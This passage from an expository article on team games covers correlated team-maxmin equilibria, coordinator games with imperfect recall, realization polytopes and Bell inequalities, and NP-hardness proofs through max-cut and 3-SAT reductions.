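A's linear program does not depend on how B's members randomize. In two-against-two pennies, A's shared coin guarantees 1/2 whether B's players share a coin, toss separate ones or always show heads. A loses nothing by preparing for a well-coordinated opposing team. A can do better only if B's members cannot share random numbers and must commit first, so that A can reply to their strategies.

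### One value and interchangeable strategies

All TMECors of a game give A the same payoff, $v^*$. Nash equilibria among the individual players can give A different payoffs. In two-against-two pennies, for example, some give A 0 and others give A 1.

A game may have several TMECors, but the teams don't have to agree on which one to play. If $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria, then so are $(x,y')$ and $(x',y)$, because both $x$ and $x'$ guarantee A at least $v^*$, and both $y$ and $y'$ hold A to at most $v^*$. Game theorists call this property exchangeability. Each team can therefore solve its own program and play any optimal solution.

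*Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* contrasts this with Nash equilibria in multiplayer games. These are generally neither unique nor exchangeable, so players who each choose a strategy alone can hardly expect to arrive at one together. The pennies game has two Nash equilibria in which A receives 0:

- A's players both show heads and B's both show tails.
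- A's players both show tails and B's both show heads.

Suppose A's first member follows the first equilibrium and its second member follows the second equilibrium, while B's players follow the first. A's players then show heads and tails, and B's players both show tails. A still receives 0, but its first member could raise this to 1 by switching to tails, so the combination is not a Nash equilibrium.

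Exchangeability holds between the teams but not between teammates, who must use the same draw from the same distribution. A's members could agree on the optimal distribution and still fail to coordinate. If they share a coin but one reads heads as "play HH" and the other reads it as "play TT", each still shows heads half the time, but their pennies never match and A receives nothing against B's optimal strategy. In the earlier envelope example, teammates must number the envelopes the same way.

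### How many joint plans a team needs

A team always has an optimal strategy that uses no more joint plans than the opposing team has, even if its own number of joint plans is huge. This follows from counting the equations in A's program.

Suppose B has $k$ joint plans. Add a constant to every payoff, if necessary, so that all of them are positive. The same strategies remain optimal and $v$ rises by the constant, so $v$ is now certainly above zero. For each plan $\rho$ of B, let the slack $s_\rho\ge0$ be the amount by which A's payoff against $\rho$ exceeds $v$:

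$$\sum_\pi x_\pi\,u(\pi,\rho)-v-s_\rho=0 .$$

This gives $k$ equations, and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 gives one more. The unknowns are the probabilities, the slacks and $v$.

If an optimal solution has more than $k+1$ positive unknowns, there are more positive unknowns than equations, so we can change some of them together while every equation still holds. This change cannot affect $v$, because otherwise making it in one direction or the other would raise $v$ above its maximum. We can therefore continue the change until some probability or slack reaches zero. Repeating this until no such change is possible gives a basic solution, in which the equations completely determine the positive unknowns.

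A basic solution has at most $k+1$ positive unknowns, and one of them is $v$, so at most $k$ joint plans have positive probability. Celli and Gatti use this kind of count for a team facing one adversary, citing a 1950 result by Shapley and Snow. Positive slacks also count toward the $k+1$, so A uses at most as many plans as B has plans that hold A to exactly $v$.

In two-against-two pennies, $k=4$ and there are five equations. Exactly five unknowns are positive at the solution, and all of them equal 1/2:

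$$x_{HH},\quad x_{TT},\quad s_{HT},\quad s_{TH},\quad v .$$

The count holds because $v$ is positive, even though some payoffs in this game are not. Two of B's plans have positive slack, because A would receive 1 rather than 1/2 against them. The count therefore allows at most two of A's joint plans to have positive probability.

The reduction can be large when a team faces a single opponent. Four teammates with ten actions each have 10,000 joint plans, but against an opponent with ten actions they need at most ten. Some games require all ten. In the matching game of Basilico and colleagues, the team wins only if every player, including the opponent, picks the same action. If the team never played one of the ten plans in which its members match, the opponent could always choose that plan's action and the team would never win.

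Basic solutions also explain why the optimal probabilities can always be rational when the payoffs are. A basic solution comes from solving linear equations, which takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so rational coefficients give rational answers. In the earlier game with irrational TME probabilities, the best correlated strategy puts probability 2/3 on the first pair of actions. The teammates can play it exactly by rolling one die before the game and choosing that pair on a roll of one to four, but no fixed number of dice rolls can produce the irrational TME probabilities exactly.

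When the opponents are also a large team, $k$ may be enormous, but a team that accepts a small loss can use far fewer plans. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Draw $N$ joint plans independently from A's optimal distribution, keeping any repeats, and let A pick uniformly from this list. The chance that the list does worse than $v^*-\varepsilon$ against a given plan of B is at most $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$, by a standard bound on averages. If $N$ is greater than $\ln k/(2\varepsilon^2)$, these chances add up to less than 1 over all of B's plans, so some list comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value against all of them. Basilico and colleagues trace such simple strategies to a 1994 paper by Lipton and Young. Ten opponents with ten actions each have ten billion joint plans, but a list of 1,152 plans is enough against them for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The argument proves that a suitable list exists,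 but drawing one this way requires already knowing the optimal distribution.

In a game tree, the exact bound is much lower than the number of the opponent's plans. Celli and Gatti show that against one adversary, a team needs at most as many joint plans as the adversary has sequences. A sequence is a list of the adversary's own moves up to some point in the game, and the empty list at the start counts as one. Player 2 in Kuhn poker, for example, has 64 pure strategies but only 13 sequences. The number of sequences grows no faster than the tree, so a team always has an optimal strategy short enough to write down, but it is hard to find the right plans among exponentially many.

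## Game trees: the team as one player who forgets

Every finite game tree has a payoff table, so the linear program for two correlated teams also covers games with hidden cards. But the table is far too large to use. The smallest test game in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* is a version of Kuhn poker with three cards, in which two players collude against a third. Each colluder has 12 information sets with two actions at each, so the pair has $2^{24}$ joint plans, or about 16.8 million. With 12 cards, the pair has $2^{96}$, or about $8\times10^{28}$.

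A single player can avoid this growth. Player 2 in ordinary Kuhn poker has 64 pure strategies, but 13 numbers, one for each sequence, describe everything that matters about a mixed strategy. This works because Player 2 has perfect recall. Each colluder has perfect recall too, but the pair treated as one player does not, because neither colluder sees the other's card.

### The coordinator

Carminati and colleagues replace each team with a coordinator, an imaginary single player who makes all the team's decisions. The tree, the chance moves and the information sets stay the same. The coordinator takes over every member's information sets and receives the team's total payoff.

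At each information set, the coordinator knows only what the team member acting there knows. When one colluding poker player acts, the coordinator knows that player's card. When the partner acts, the coordinator knows the partner's card but has forgotten the first one. The coordinator therefore has imperfect recall, even though each team member has perfect recall.

Each term for teams has a counterpart for the coordinator:

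| Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|
| Joint plan | Pure strategy |
| Correlated team strategy | Mixed strategy |
| Independent strategies | Behavioural strategy |
| TMECor | Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies |
| TME | Behavioural strategy with the best guarantee |

A behavioural strategy gives a probability for each action at each information set, and the player draws independently at every information set reached. With a mixed strategy, the player draws only once, before the game.

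Conversely, Carminati and colleagues prove that every two-player zero-sum game of imperfect recall is the coordinator game of some team game. They construct the team game by giving each information set to a different player and dividing the original player's payoff equally among the new players.

Suppose Player 1 in Kuhn poker forgets the card after checking. Player 1 then has four information sets: one for the opening move with each of the three cards, and one for replying to a bet. Four teammates can each take one. Three make the opening move, each for a different card, and the fourth decides whether to call without knowing the card. Each teammate acts at most once, so has nothing to forget. Merging the four into one player gives the forgetful Player 1 again.

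This construction would fail for an absent-minded player, who may not know whether they have already acted at an information set, because the new player given that set would be absent-minded too. Carminati and colleagues rule out absent-mindedness by assuming that all positions in an information set come after the same number of moves.

Because of this equivalence, research on forgetful players also applies to teams, including research done for other purposes. For example, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, point out that poker programs often play a simplified game in which a player deliberately forgets details, because remembering everything would make the game too large.

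### Kuhn's theorem

In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can do as well with behavioural strategies as with mixed ones. As *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states the result, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, one that reaches each position in the tree with the same probability.

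To convert a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, the player looks at each information set and keeps only the plans that could have led there. The probability of an action is the fraction of those plans' total probability that belongs to plans choosing it. Suppose that Player 1, when holding the queen, plans to bet with probability 1/2, to check and then call with probability 1/8, and to check and then fold with probability 3/8. The equivalent behavioural strategy bets with probability 1/2. If Player 1 has checked and now faces a bet, only the last two plans remain. Their total probability is 1/2, so the probability of calling is $\tfrac18\div\tfrac12=\tfrac14$.

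This works because the same plans lead to every position in the information set. Player 2 may hold the king or the jack, but Player 1 has made the same moves in both cases. For a coordinator, different plans may lead to different positions in the same information set. In two-against-two pennies, the coordinator of team A chooses the first penny and then the second, without remembering the first. To follow the shared coin, the coordinator must choose heads for the second penny after heads on the first, and tails after tails. But both positions are in the same information set, so a behavioural strategy must choose heads with the same probability in each.

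Kuhn's theorem also justifies the third row of the table. A team member who randomizes alone might draw a whole pure strategy before the game. Since each member has perfect recall, drawing an action separately at each information set gives the same result.

If coordinators could use only behavioural strategies, some games would have no equilibrium. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* cites a 2008 counterexample by Wichardt, and two-against-two pennies is another. If the coordinators had an equilibrium, A would get the same payoff whichever committed first, but with independent strategies A gets 1/4 by committing first and 3/4 by committing second.

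### The signalling game

The coordinator forgets something more important, a random bit, in the signalling game of Carminati and colleagues, described earlier. Player 1 sees the random bit and publicly announces a bit. Player 2, a teammate, and Player 3, the opponent, then separately guess the bit Player 1 saw. The team receives 1 if Player 2 is right and Player 3 is wrong, and −1 otherwise. The coordinator knows the random bit when deciding for Player 1 but only the announcement when deciding for Player 2.

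Suppose first that the teammates randomize independently, and that Player 3 knows their probabilities. After a given announcement, let $p$ be the probability that the bit is 1, and $r$ the probability that Player 2 guesses 1. Player 2's draw has no connection with the bit beyond the announcement, so the two probabilities multiply:

- If Player 3 guesses 0, the team wins when the bit is 1 and Player 2 guesses 1, which has probability $pr$.
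- If Player 3 guesses 1, the team wins when the bit is 0 and Player 2 guesses 0, which has probability $(1-p)(1-r)$.

The same two expressions appeared in two-against-two pennies, where the smaller of them could never exceed 1/4. This limit applies after either announcement, so the team can guarantee winning at most a quarter of its games. It can achieve this if Player 1 announces a random bit and Player 2 guesses at random. The value with independent strategies is therefore

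$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot(-1)=-\tfrac12 .$$

With the secret coin, Player 1 tells the truth after heads and lies after tails, and Player 2 repeats the announcement after heads and reverses it after tails. Player 2 is then always right, while Player 3 learns nothing and is wrong half the time. The team's expected payoff is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$. The team cannot guarantee more, because Player 3 can guess at random and be right half the time whatever the team does. The value with correlated strategies is therefore 0.

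The team has 16 joint plans and uses the secret coin to choose between two of them. Player 2 knows which plan the team drew, so can work out what Player 1 saw. Under a behavioural strategy, the players draw separately, so Player 2 does not know the result of Player 1's draw.

### One number for each final position

A correlated strategy assigns a probability to every joint plan, but a much shorter list of numbers determines its payoff. For a joint plan $\pi$ of team A and a final position $z$, let $\pi[z]$ be 1 if $\pi$ chooses every action that A must take to reach $z$, and 0 otherwise. Define $\rho[z]$ the same way for a joint plan $\rho$ of team B. Let $c(z)$ be the product of the chance probabilities on the path to $z$, and let $u(z)$ be A's payoff at $z$.

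Play reaches $z$ only if chance, A and B all choose the actions on the path. Since the two teams draw their plans separately, A's expected payoff is

$$u(\mu_A,\mu_B)=\sum_z u(z)\,c(z)\Bigl(\sum_\pi \mu_A(\pi)\,\pi[z]\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_\rho \mu_B(\rho)\,\rho[z]\Bigr).$$

If $\mu_B$ is fixed, this is a weighted sum of the probabilities $\mu_A(\pi)$, and the same is true with the teams exchanged. The payoff is therefore bilinear, as it was for the payoff table. Farina points out that A's distribution enters the formula only through the first bracket. The numbers in that bracket form A's realization vector:

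$$\omega_A[z]=\sum_\pi\mu_A(\pi)\,\pi[z].$$

The entry for $z$ in the realization vector $\omega_A$ is the probability that A's own choices allow the game to end at $z$. Two correlated strategies with the same realization vector earn the same payoff against every opponent, so the team can plan with $\omega_A$ instead of the correlated strategy $\mu_A$. In the three-card collusion game, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with 78, and in the 12-card game it replaces about $8\times10^{28}$ with 17,160.

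The signalling game has 16 final positions, but eight entries are enough because Player 3's guess does not affect the team's contribution. The table gives these entries for the two plans in the secret-coin strategy, for the strategy itself, and for teammates who each toss their own coin.

| Bit, announcement, Player 2's guess | Truth, then repeat | Lie, then reverse | Secret coin | Separate coins |
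|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each column adds up to 2 rather than 1 because a realization vector leaves out the probabilities of the chance move and of the opponent's choices, so it is not a probability distribution over final positions.

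### Why a linear program still exists

The team cannot choose the eight numbers freely. For instance, if Player 1 always announces 0, no strategy lets Player 2 guess correctly every time. To optimize over realization vectors, the team needs to know which ones its strategies can produce.

These vectors form a convex polytope, the set of all mixtures of a finite list of points. The proof has two parts:

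1. Write $\omega^\pi$ for the realization vector of a single joint plan $\pi$. By definition, a correlated strategy $\mu$ has the vector $\sum_\pi\mu(\pi)\,\omega^\pi$. This is a mixture of the vectors $\omega^\pi$, and there are finitely many of them.
2. Conversely, take any mixture $\sum_\pi\lambda_\pi\,\omega^\pi$, where the weights $\lambda_\pi$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The team can produce it by drawing each plan $\pi$ with probability $\lambda_\pi$.

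Farina derives this from the more general fact that a linear map always turns a polytope into a polytope. The second part of the proof fails for teammates who randomize independently, because they cannot draw a joint plan.

A finite number of linear equations and inequalities can describe any polytope. If $\Omega_A$ is the polytope of A's realization vectors, A's best strategy therefore still solves a linear program:

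$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_z u(z)\,c(z)\,\rho[z]\,\omega[z]\;\ge\; v &&\text{for every joint plan }\rho\text{ of B},\\
& \omega\in\Omega_A .
\end{aligned}$$

The program has one variable for each final position, plus $v$. Whether it is small enough to write down depends on how many inequalities its two constraints require.

### The sequence form of a player with perfect recall

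The sequence form, which Romanovskii discovered in 1962 and von Stengel later rediscovered, is a short description of the strategies of a single player with perfect recall. It has one variable $q[\sigma]$ for each of the player's sequences $\sigma$, equal to the probability that the player's own choices follow that sequence. The empty sequence has $q[\varnothing]=1$. At each information set, the variable for the sequence leading there equals the sum of the variables for that sequence extended by each available action.

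If Player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the queen, the equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
q[\text{bet}]+q[\text{check}]&=1,\\
q[\text{check, call}]+q[\text{check, fold}]&=q[\text{check}].
\end{aligned}$$

The jack and the king each give two more equations. With $q[\varnothing]=1$, there are seven equations for 13 nonnegative variables. They describe everything that Player 1 can do, because any solution gives a behavioural strategy. For instance, dividing $q[\text{check, call}]$ by $q[\text{check}]$ gives the probability of calling after a check. Each entry of the realization vector is the value of $q$ for the player's last sequence on the way to the corresponding final position.

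Each equation requires the information set to have a single preceding sequence, whose probability the player then splits among the available actions. In the signalling game, the coordinator has no single preceding sequence when Player 2 hears the announcement 0, because Player 1 may have seen 0 and told the truth, or seen 1 and lied.

The sequence form is still useful when a team faces a single opponent with perfect recall. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* uses linear programming duality to replace the constraints for all of the opponent's pure strategies with one for each of the opponent's sequences. In the signalling game, let $v_m$ be the probability, in the worst case for the team, that the announcement is $m$ and the team wins. Write $\omega(s,m,g)$ for the entry with bit $s$, announcement $m$ and guess $g$ by Player 2. To maximize its probability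 of winning, the team solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & v_0+v_1\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v_m\le\tfrac12\,\omega(1,m,1) &&\text{(Player 3 guesses 0 after hearing }m),\\
& v_m\le\tfrac12\,\omega(0,m,0) &&\text{(Player 3 guesses 1 after hearing }m),\\
& \omega\in\Omega_A .
\end{aligned}$$

The entries for bit 1 add up to 1, so summing the first constraint over both announcements gives $v_0+v_1\le 1/2$. The secret coin reaches this limit with $v_0=v_1=1/4$. Here the four inequalities replace only four pure strategies of Player 3. If Player 1 could make ten different announcements, 20 inequalities would replace 1,024 pure strategies.

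The team's own constraint, $\omega\in\Omega_A$, remains. If the opponents are a team as well, their side of the program has the same difficulty.

### When forgetting does little harm

Imperfect recall does not always make the polytope complicated. The two small games described earlier, from *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, illustrate this. In both, an adversary goes left or right, and then two teammates each choose between two actions. The second teammate sees neither of the earlier moves.

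If the first teammate sees nothing either, the coordinator forgets only its own earlier choice, which it can recover from the joint plan. The realization polytope is the same as if the coordinator remembered that choice, so sequence-form equations describe the polytope.

If the first teammate sees the adversary's move, the coordinator forgets that too, and the joint plan does not reveal it. A realization vector now has to satisfy three equations:

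- The four entries after a move to the right add up to 1.
- The second teammate chooses one of the two actions with the same total probability after left as after right.
- The same holds for the other action.

With the condition that no entry is negative, these describe the polytope completely.

Gimbert and colleagues study the difference between forgetting one's own actions and forgetting other information. A player has A-loss recall if everything they forget results from forgetting one of their own actions. If such a player has no opponent, an algorithm can find an optimal strategy in polynomial time.

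Some games have this property only after the moves change order. In an example from the paper, chance rolls a die and two teammates, Alice and Bob, each choose a side of a coin. They win if their sides match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. Alice learns which pair of numbers (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on) contains the result, and Bob learns nothing. When Bob chooses after Alice, the coordinator has forgotten what Alice learned. But Bob can just as well choose first, since he sees nothing. The coordinator then forgets only Bob's choice by the time Alice acts.

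The same reordering explains why the polytope stays simple when the first teammate sees the adversary's move, because the second teammate could also choose first. Reordering does not help in the signalling game, because Player 2 has to hear the announcement before guessing. Gimbert and colleagues prove that every game without absent-mindedness is equivalent to one with A-loss recall, but the new game can be exponentially larger.

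*Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* left open which games of imperfect recall have polytopes with short descriptions. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* gives a partial answer for teams of two, using a condition that Farina and Sandholm introduced in 2020. Two information sets, one from each teammate, are linked if a single play of the game can pass through both. If we choose two information sets of one teammate that follow the same earlier moves by that teammate, and two of the other's in the same way, there are four possible links between the pairs. The game is "triangle-free" if no such choice has more than two links. Equations like those of the sequence form then describe the team's strategies exactly, and a TMECor takes only polynomial time to compute.

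Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid simultaneously for a series of prizes, is triangle-free. The other games tested in the paper, liar's dice and two kinds of poker, are not.

### Exponentially many inequalities

The CHSH game, described earlier, shows what goes wrong when both teammates have private information. Alice and Bob each receive one of two questions and give one of two answers. Every pair of questions can occur, so all four links are present.

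The team's realization vector has 16 entries, one for each combination of questions and answers. Equations like those of the sequence form require the entries for each pair of questions to add up to 1. They also require Alice's answers to have the same probabilities whichever question Bob receives, and the reverse. The Popescu–Rohrlich box satisfies all these equations, yet no correlated strategy can reproduce it. The description therefore lacks an inequality. If $W(s,t)$ is the probability of winning when the questions are $s$ and $t$, then

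$$W(0,0)+W(0,1)+W(1,0)+W(1,1)\;\le\;3 ,$$

because a joint plan can win for at most three of the four pairs. The box reaches 4. The inequality has eight versions, since any of the four pairs can be the exceptional one and the winning answers can be reversed. Adding all eight completes the description.

Physicists know this as a Bell inequality, after John Bell, who in 1964 used a similar one to show that quantum mechanics conflicts with any local theory. *Bell nonlocality* (Brunner, Cavalcanti et al., 2013) explains the idea with two PhD students who try to imitate measurements on a pair of distant particles. The students can agree on a strategy and share random data beforehand, but cannot communicate once they know which measurements to imitate. A correlated team is in the same position, so the inequalities that limit the students also describe the team's realization polytope.

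The number of inequalities grows very quickly with the number of private signals. If each teammate receives one of $n$ signals and chooses between two actions, the realization vector has $4n^2$ entries and the team has $2^{2n}$ joint plans. For $n=10$, that is 400 entries and about a million joint plans. *Deriving Tight Bell Inequalities for 2 Parties with Many 2-valued Observables* reports 44,368,793 inequalities for this case, all of them necessary to the description. No two differ only by a relabelling of the players, signals or actions, and the list is incomplete.

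Extra variables can sometimes greatly reduce the number of inequalities a description needs. Avis and Tiwary (2013), in *On the extension complexity of combinatorial polytopes*, prove that here the number must grow exponentially with $n$ even with extra variables.

The proof represents a joint plan as a division of points into two groups, with one point for each of Alice's signals, one for each of Bob's, and one reference point. A signal's point is in the reference point's group if the plan answers that signal with 0, and in the other group if it answers with 1. Each division is described by which linked points it separates. The polytope of these descriptions is a cut polytope, and it is the team's realization polytope in different coordinates.

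If we keep only the plans in which Alice and Bob give the same answer to the same signal, their points for each signal always lie in the same group, so we can merge them. This leaves $n+1$ points, each linked to every other. Adding a few equations to a short description of the original polytope would give a short description of the smaller polytope for these plans. But Fiorini and colleagues proved in 2012 that the smaller polytope has no short description, so the original has none either.

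Their proof uses a table of slacks. Each row stands for a valid inequality, each column for a corner of the polytope, and each entry is the amount by which that corner satisfies that inequality with room to spare. Yannakakis had shown that a description with $N$ inequalities makes it possible to write the table as a sum of $N$ simple tables, each the product of a nonnegative column and a nonnegative row. The table for the cut polytope contains the entries

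$$\bigl(|S\cap T|-1\bigr)^2$$

for all pairs of subsets $S$ and $T$ of the $n$ signals. An entry is zero exactly when $S$ and $T$ have one element in common. The positive entries of each simple table form a rectangle, which must avoid all of these zeros, and it takes exponentially many such rectangles to cover the other entries.

This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about what computers can do quickly. It does not settle how hard it is to find the team's best strategy, because some problems with fast algorithms also have polytopes with exponentially many inequalities. The next section gives evidence that the team's problem is hard.

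## Why the problem is hard: more teammates and private information

The number of joint plans a team has grows in two ways. Each extra teammate multiplies it by the number of strategies that teammate has, and each extra information set (a situation in which a teammate might have to act) multiplies it by the number of actions available there. Celli and Gatti show that either kind of growth is enough to make a TMECor hard to find, whether the team has two members with many information sets each or many members with one each.

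### More teammates

If every player has 10 actions, two teammates have 100 joint plans and six have 1,000,000, so a game between two teams of six has a payoff table with $10^{12}$ entries.

Computer scientists compare an algorithm's running time with the length of its input. When the input is the full payoff table, the linear program is still efficient by this measure, because it is no larger than the table and a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the table's size. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players, and many games have a far shorter description. For those games, a running time polynomial in the table's size may not be polynomial in the length of the description.

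Suppose the members of a team are points on a graph, with lines called edges joining some pairs of them. Each member chooses heads or tails, and the team earns 1 for every edge whose two ends choose differently. There is no opponent and no hidden information. A list of the edges describes the game completely. With 50 members, the list has at most 1,225 entries, while the payoff table has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

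A joint plan divides the members into two groups, and its payoff is the number of edges that run between the groups. The best joint plan is therefore a maximum cut of the graph. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that finding one is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every question in NP.

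In a ring of five members, an edge earns a point when one of its members chooses heads and the other chooses tails. A walk once round the ring ends at the member where it began, so it must cross an even number of these edges, and the team cannot earn all 5 points. The plan H, T, H, T, H earns 4, because the last and first members are the only neighbours who choose the same side. Of the 32 joint plans, 10 earn 4 points, 20 earn 2 and 2 earn nothing.

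This becomes a zero-sum game if an opponent secretly picks one edge of the ring and the team receives 1 when the ends of that edge differ. If the team draws one of its ten best plans at random, the ends of each edge differ with probability 4/5. If the opponent picks an edge at random, no joint plan wins more than 4/5 of the time. The value of the game is therefore 4/5.

Without shared random numbers, the team can guarantee only 1/2. Each member chooses independently and may favour heads, tails or neither. Two neighbours differ with probability above 1/2 only if one favours heads and the other favours tails. This cannot hold for every pair of neighbours in a ring of five, so some pair differs with probability at most 1/2.

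This game also has a small tree. After the opponent picks an edge, only the two members at its ends need to move, which gives four final positions per edge and 20 in all. A member who has to move does not know which edge the opponent picked, so each member has one information set. A ring of 51 members would have 204 final positions but $2^{51}$ joint plans.

### Two teammates in place of many

Private information lets two teammates make the choices of a much larger team. Suppose Alice sees one of the ring's five points, chosen at random, and Bob sees either the same point or the next one clockwise, with equal probability. Each answers heads or tails without knowing the other's point or answer. They win if they give the same answer when their points are the same, or different answers when their points are neighbours.

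Alice's plan now contains five answers, one for each point she might hear, and so does Bob's. To win every time, they would need identical lists in which all five pairs of neighbouring points have different answers, and no such list exists. If both use H, T, H, T, H, they win on nine of the ten possible pairs of questions.

The same construction works for any graph. If the reward for giving matching answers about the same point is high enough, Alice and Bob never gain by using different lists, and their best joint plan is a maximum cut. The problem is therefore NP-hard even for two teammates who have no opponent and answer one question each.

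### The reduction from 3-SAT

*On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* (Chu and Halpern, 2001) proves this result in a different way. Chu and Halpern were interested in situations such as Free Flight, a US aviation programme that lets pilots choose their own routes. Pilots from the same airline may share a payoff, but each must choose without knowing everything the others know.

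Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Carminati and colleagues restate the corresponding game as follows.

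1. Chance picks a clause at random, and then one of the three variables in it.
2. Player 1 sees the variable but not the clause, and declares the variable true or false.
3. Player 2 sees the clause, but neither chance's choice of variable nor Player 1's declaration. Player 2 names one of the clause's three variables.
4. The team receives 1 if Player 2 names the variable that chance picked and Player 1's declaration makes the clause true. Otherwise it receives 0.

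A pure strategy for Player 1 declares a value for every variable that might come up, so it is exactly an assignment. Player 2 knows this assignment from the joint plan. Whatever Player 2 names, chance picked the same variable with probability 1/3, so the best Player 2 can do is to name a variable whose value makes the clause true, if there is one. A clause that the assignment makes true thus gives the team 1/3 on average, and any other clause gives it nothing. If there are $m$ clauses, the team's best expected payoff is

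$$\frac13\;\max_{\text{assignments}}\;\frac{\text{number of true clauses}}{m}.$$

The value of the team's best joint plan equals 1/3 if some assignment makes every clause true, and is lower otherwise. An algorithm that found this plan in polynomial time would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The eight clauses that three variables $x$, $y$ and $z$ can form, one for each pattern of negations, together make a formula that no assignment satisfies. Suppose Player 1 declares every variable true.

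| Clause contains | Clauses of this kind | Player 2 names | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 4 | $x$ | 1/3 |
| not $x$, $y$ | 2 | $y$ | 1/3 |
| not $x$, not $y$, $z$ | 1 | $z$ | 1/3 |
| not $x$, not $y$, not $z$ | 1 | any | 0 |

The team wins with probability $\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac7{24}$. Every other assignment also makes exactly one of the eight clauses false, so the team cannot do better. With a satisfiable formula, the team could win with probability $\tfrac13=\tfrac8{24}$.

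This game has 144 final positions. Player 1 has $2^3$ pure strategies and Player 2 has $3^8$, so there are 52,488 joint plans. If the players could talk, they would win every time. Player 1 would tell Player 2 the variable, Player 2 would tell Player 1 the clause, and Player 1 would declare whichever value made the clause true.

The team's best payoff is also hard to approximate. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8, so some assignment makes at least 7/8 of them true. The team's best payoff therefore lies between 7/24 and 1/3, and the eight-clause formula gives the lowest value. In 2001 Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses can be true at once. Computing the team's best payoff to within 0.02 would distinguish them.

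Celli and Gatti obtain a stronger result by placing such games one after another. In trees $3h$ moves deep, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than a fraction $(7/8)^h$ of the best payoff, unless P = NP. For $h=10$, this fraction is about 26 percent.

### How little private information is enough

In the 3-SAT game, Player 2 always considers three chance moves possible, one for each variable in the clause. Player 1 may consider many possible, because a variable can appear in many clauses. Chu and Halpern show that the problem remains NP-complete when each player considers at most three chance moves possible. If each considers only one possible, both know the chance move, and the best plan is easy to find.

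They did not examine the case of two possibilities each, but it is easy. The problem can be drawn as a graph with a point for everything that either player might observe and a line for each chance move, joining what Player 1 would see to what Player 2 would see. No point has more than two lines, so the graph consists of separate chains and rings. A computer can work along each of these, tracking the best total payoff for each action at the current point. For a ring, it repeats the calculation for each possible action at the starting point. The CHSH game is a ring with four points, and Alice and Bob's version of the five-member ring has ten.

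A team of any size also has an easy problem if it has no opponent and the game has no chance moves. It can find the final position with the highest payoff and have each member play the moves that lead there. But an opponent can take over the role of chance, so a zero-sum game can be hard even without chance moves.

### Why the joint best response carries the difficulty

In the ring game against an opponent, the opponent chooses a probability $y_e$ for each edge $e$ and wants the lowest possible cap $w$ on the team's payoff. The opponent's linear program is

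$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & w\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{e\text{ with differing ends under }\pi} y_e\;\le\; w &&\text{for every joint plan }\pi,\\
& \sum_e y_e=1,\qquad y_e\ge0 .
\end{aligned}$$

For the ring, the linear program has six unknowns and 32 constraints from joint plans. For a graph with 50 members, it has at most 1,226 unknowns but $2^{50}$ such constraints.

An algorithm can solve the program without listing the constraints if it can find joint best responses. Given proposed values of $y$ and $w$, it finds the joint plan that earns the team the most against $y$. If that plan earns at most $w$, so does every other plan, and all the constraints hold. Otherwise, that plan's constraint is violated. A procedure that either confirms that a point satisfies every constraint or returns a violated one is called a separation oracle.

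The ellipsoid method needs only such an oracle:

1. Start with an ellipsoid (an oval in as many dimensions as there are unknowns) large enough to contain the optimal solution.
2. Give the point at its centre to the oracle. If the point violates a constraint, discard the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side. If it satisfies them all, discard the half with higher values of $w$.
3. Enclose the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid and repeat.

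With $d$ unknowns, each round multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, so the number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of unknowns and the number of digits in the payoffs. The oracle returns at most one joint plan per round. These plans determine the optimal cap, so the team can solve its own program using only them.

Conversely, anyone who can compute a TMECor can find a joint best response by replacing the opponent with chance moves that follow the opponent's fixed strategy. The team's equilibrium strategy in the new game uses only joint plans that are best responses. For a team facing one opponent, the two tasks are therefore equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. This is an instance of a general theorem by Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver that optimizing over a polytope is as hard as separating points from it.

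The ellipsoid method is slow in practice. The next section covers a faster method that also depends on repeatedly finding joint best responses.

### How hard the problem is in game trees

Complexity theorists usually classify yes-or-no questions, so they ask whether a team can guarantee at least some payoff $v$. Carminati and colleagues completed the classification for game trees:

| | Team against one player | Team against team |
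|---|---|---|
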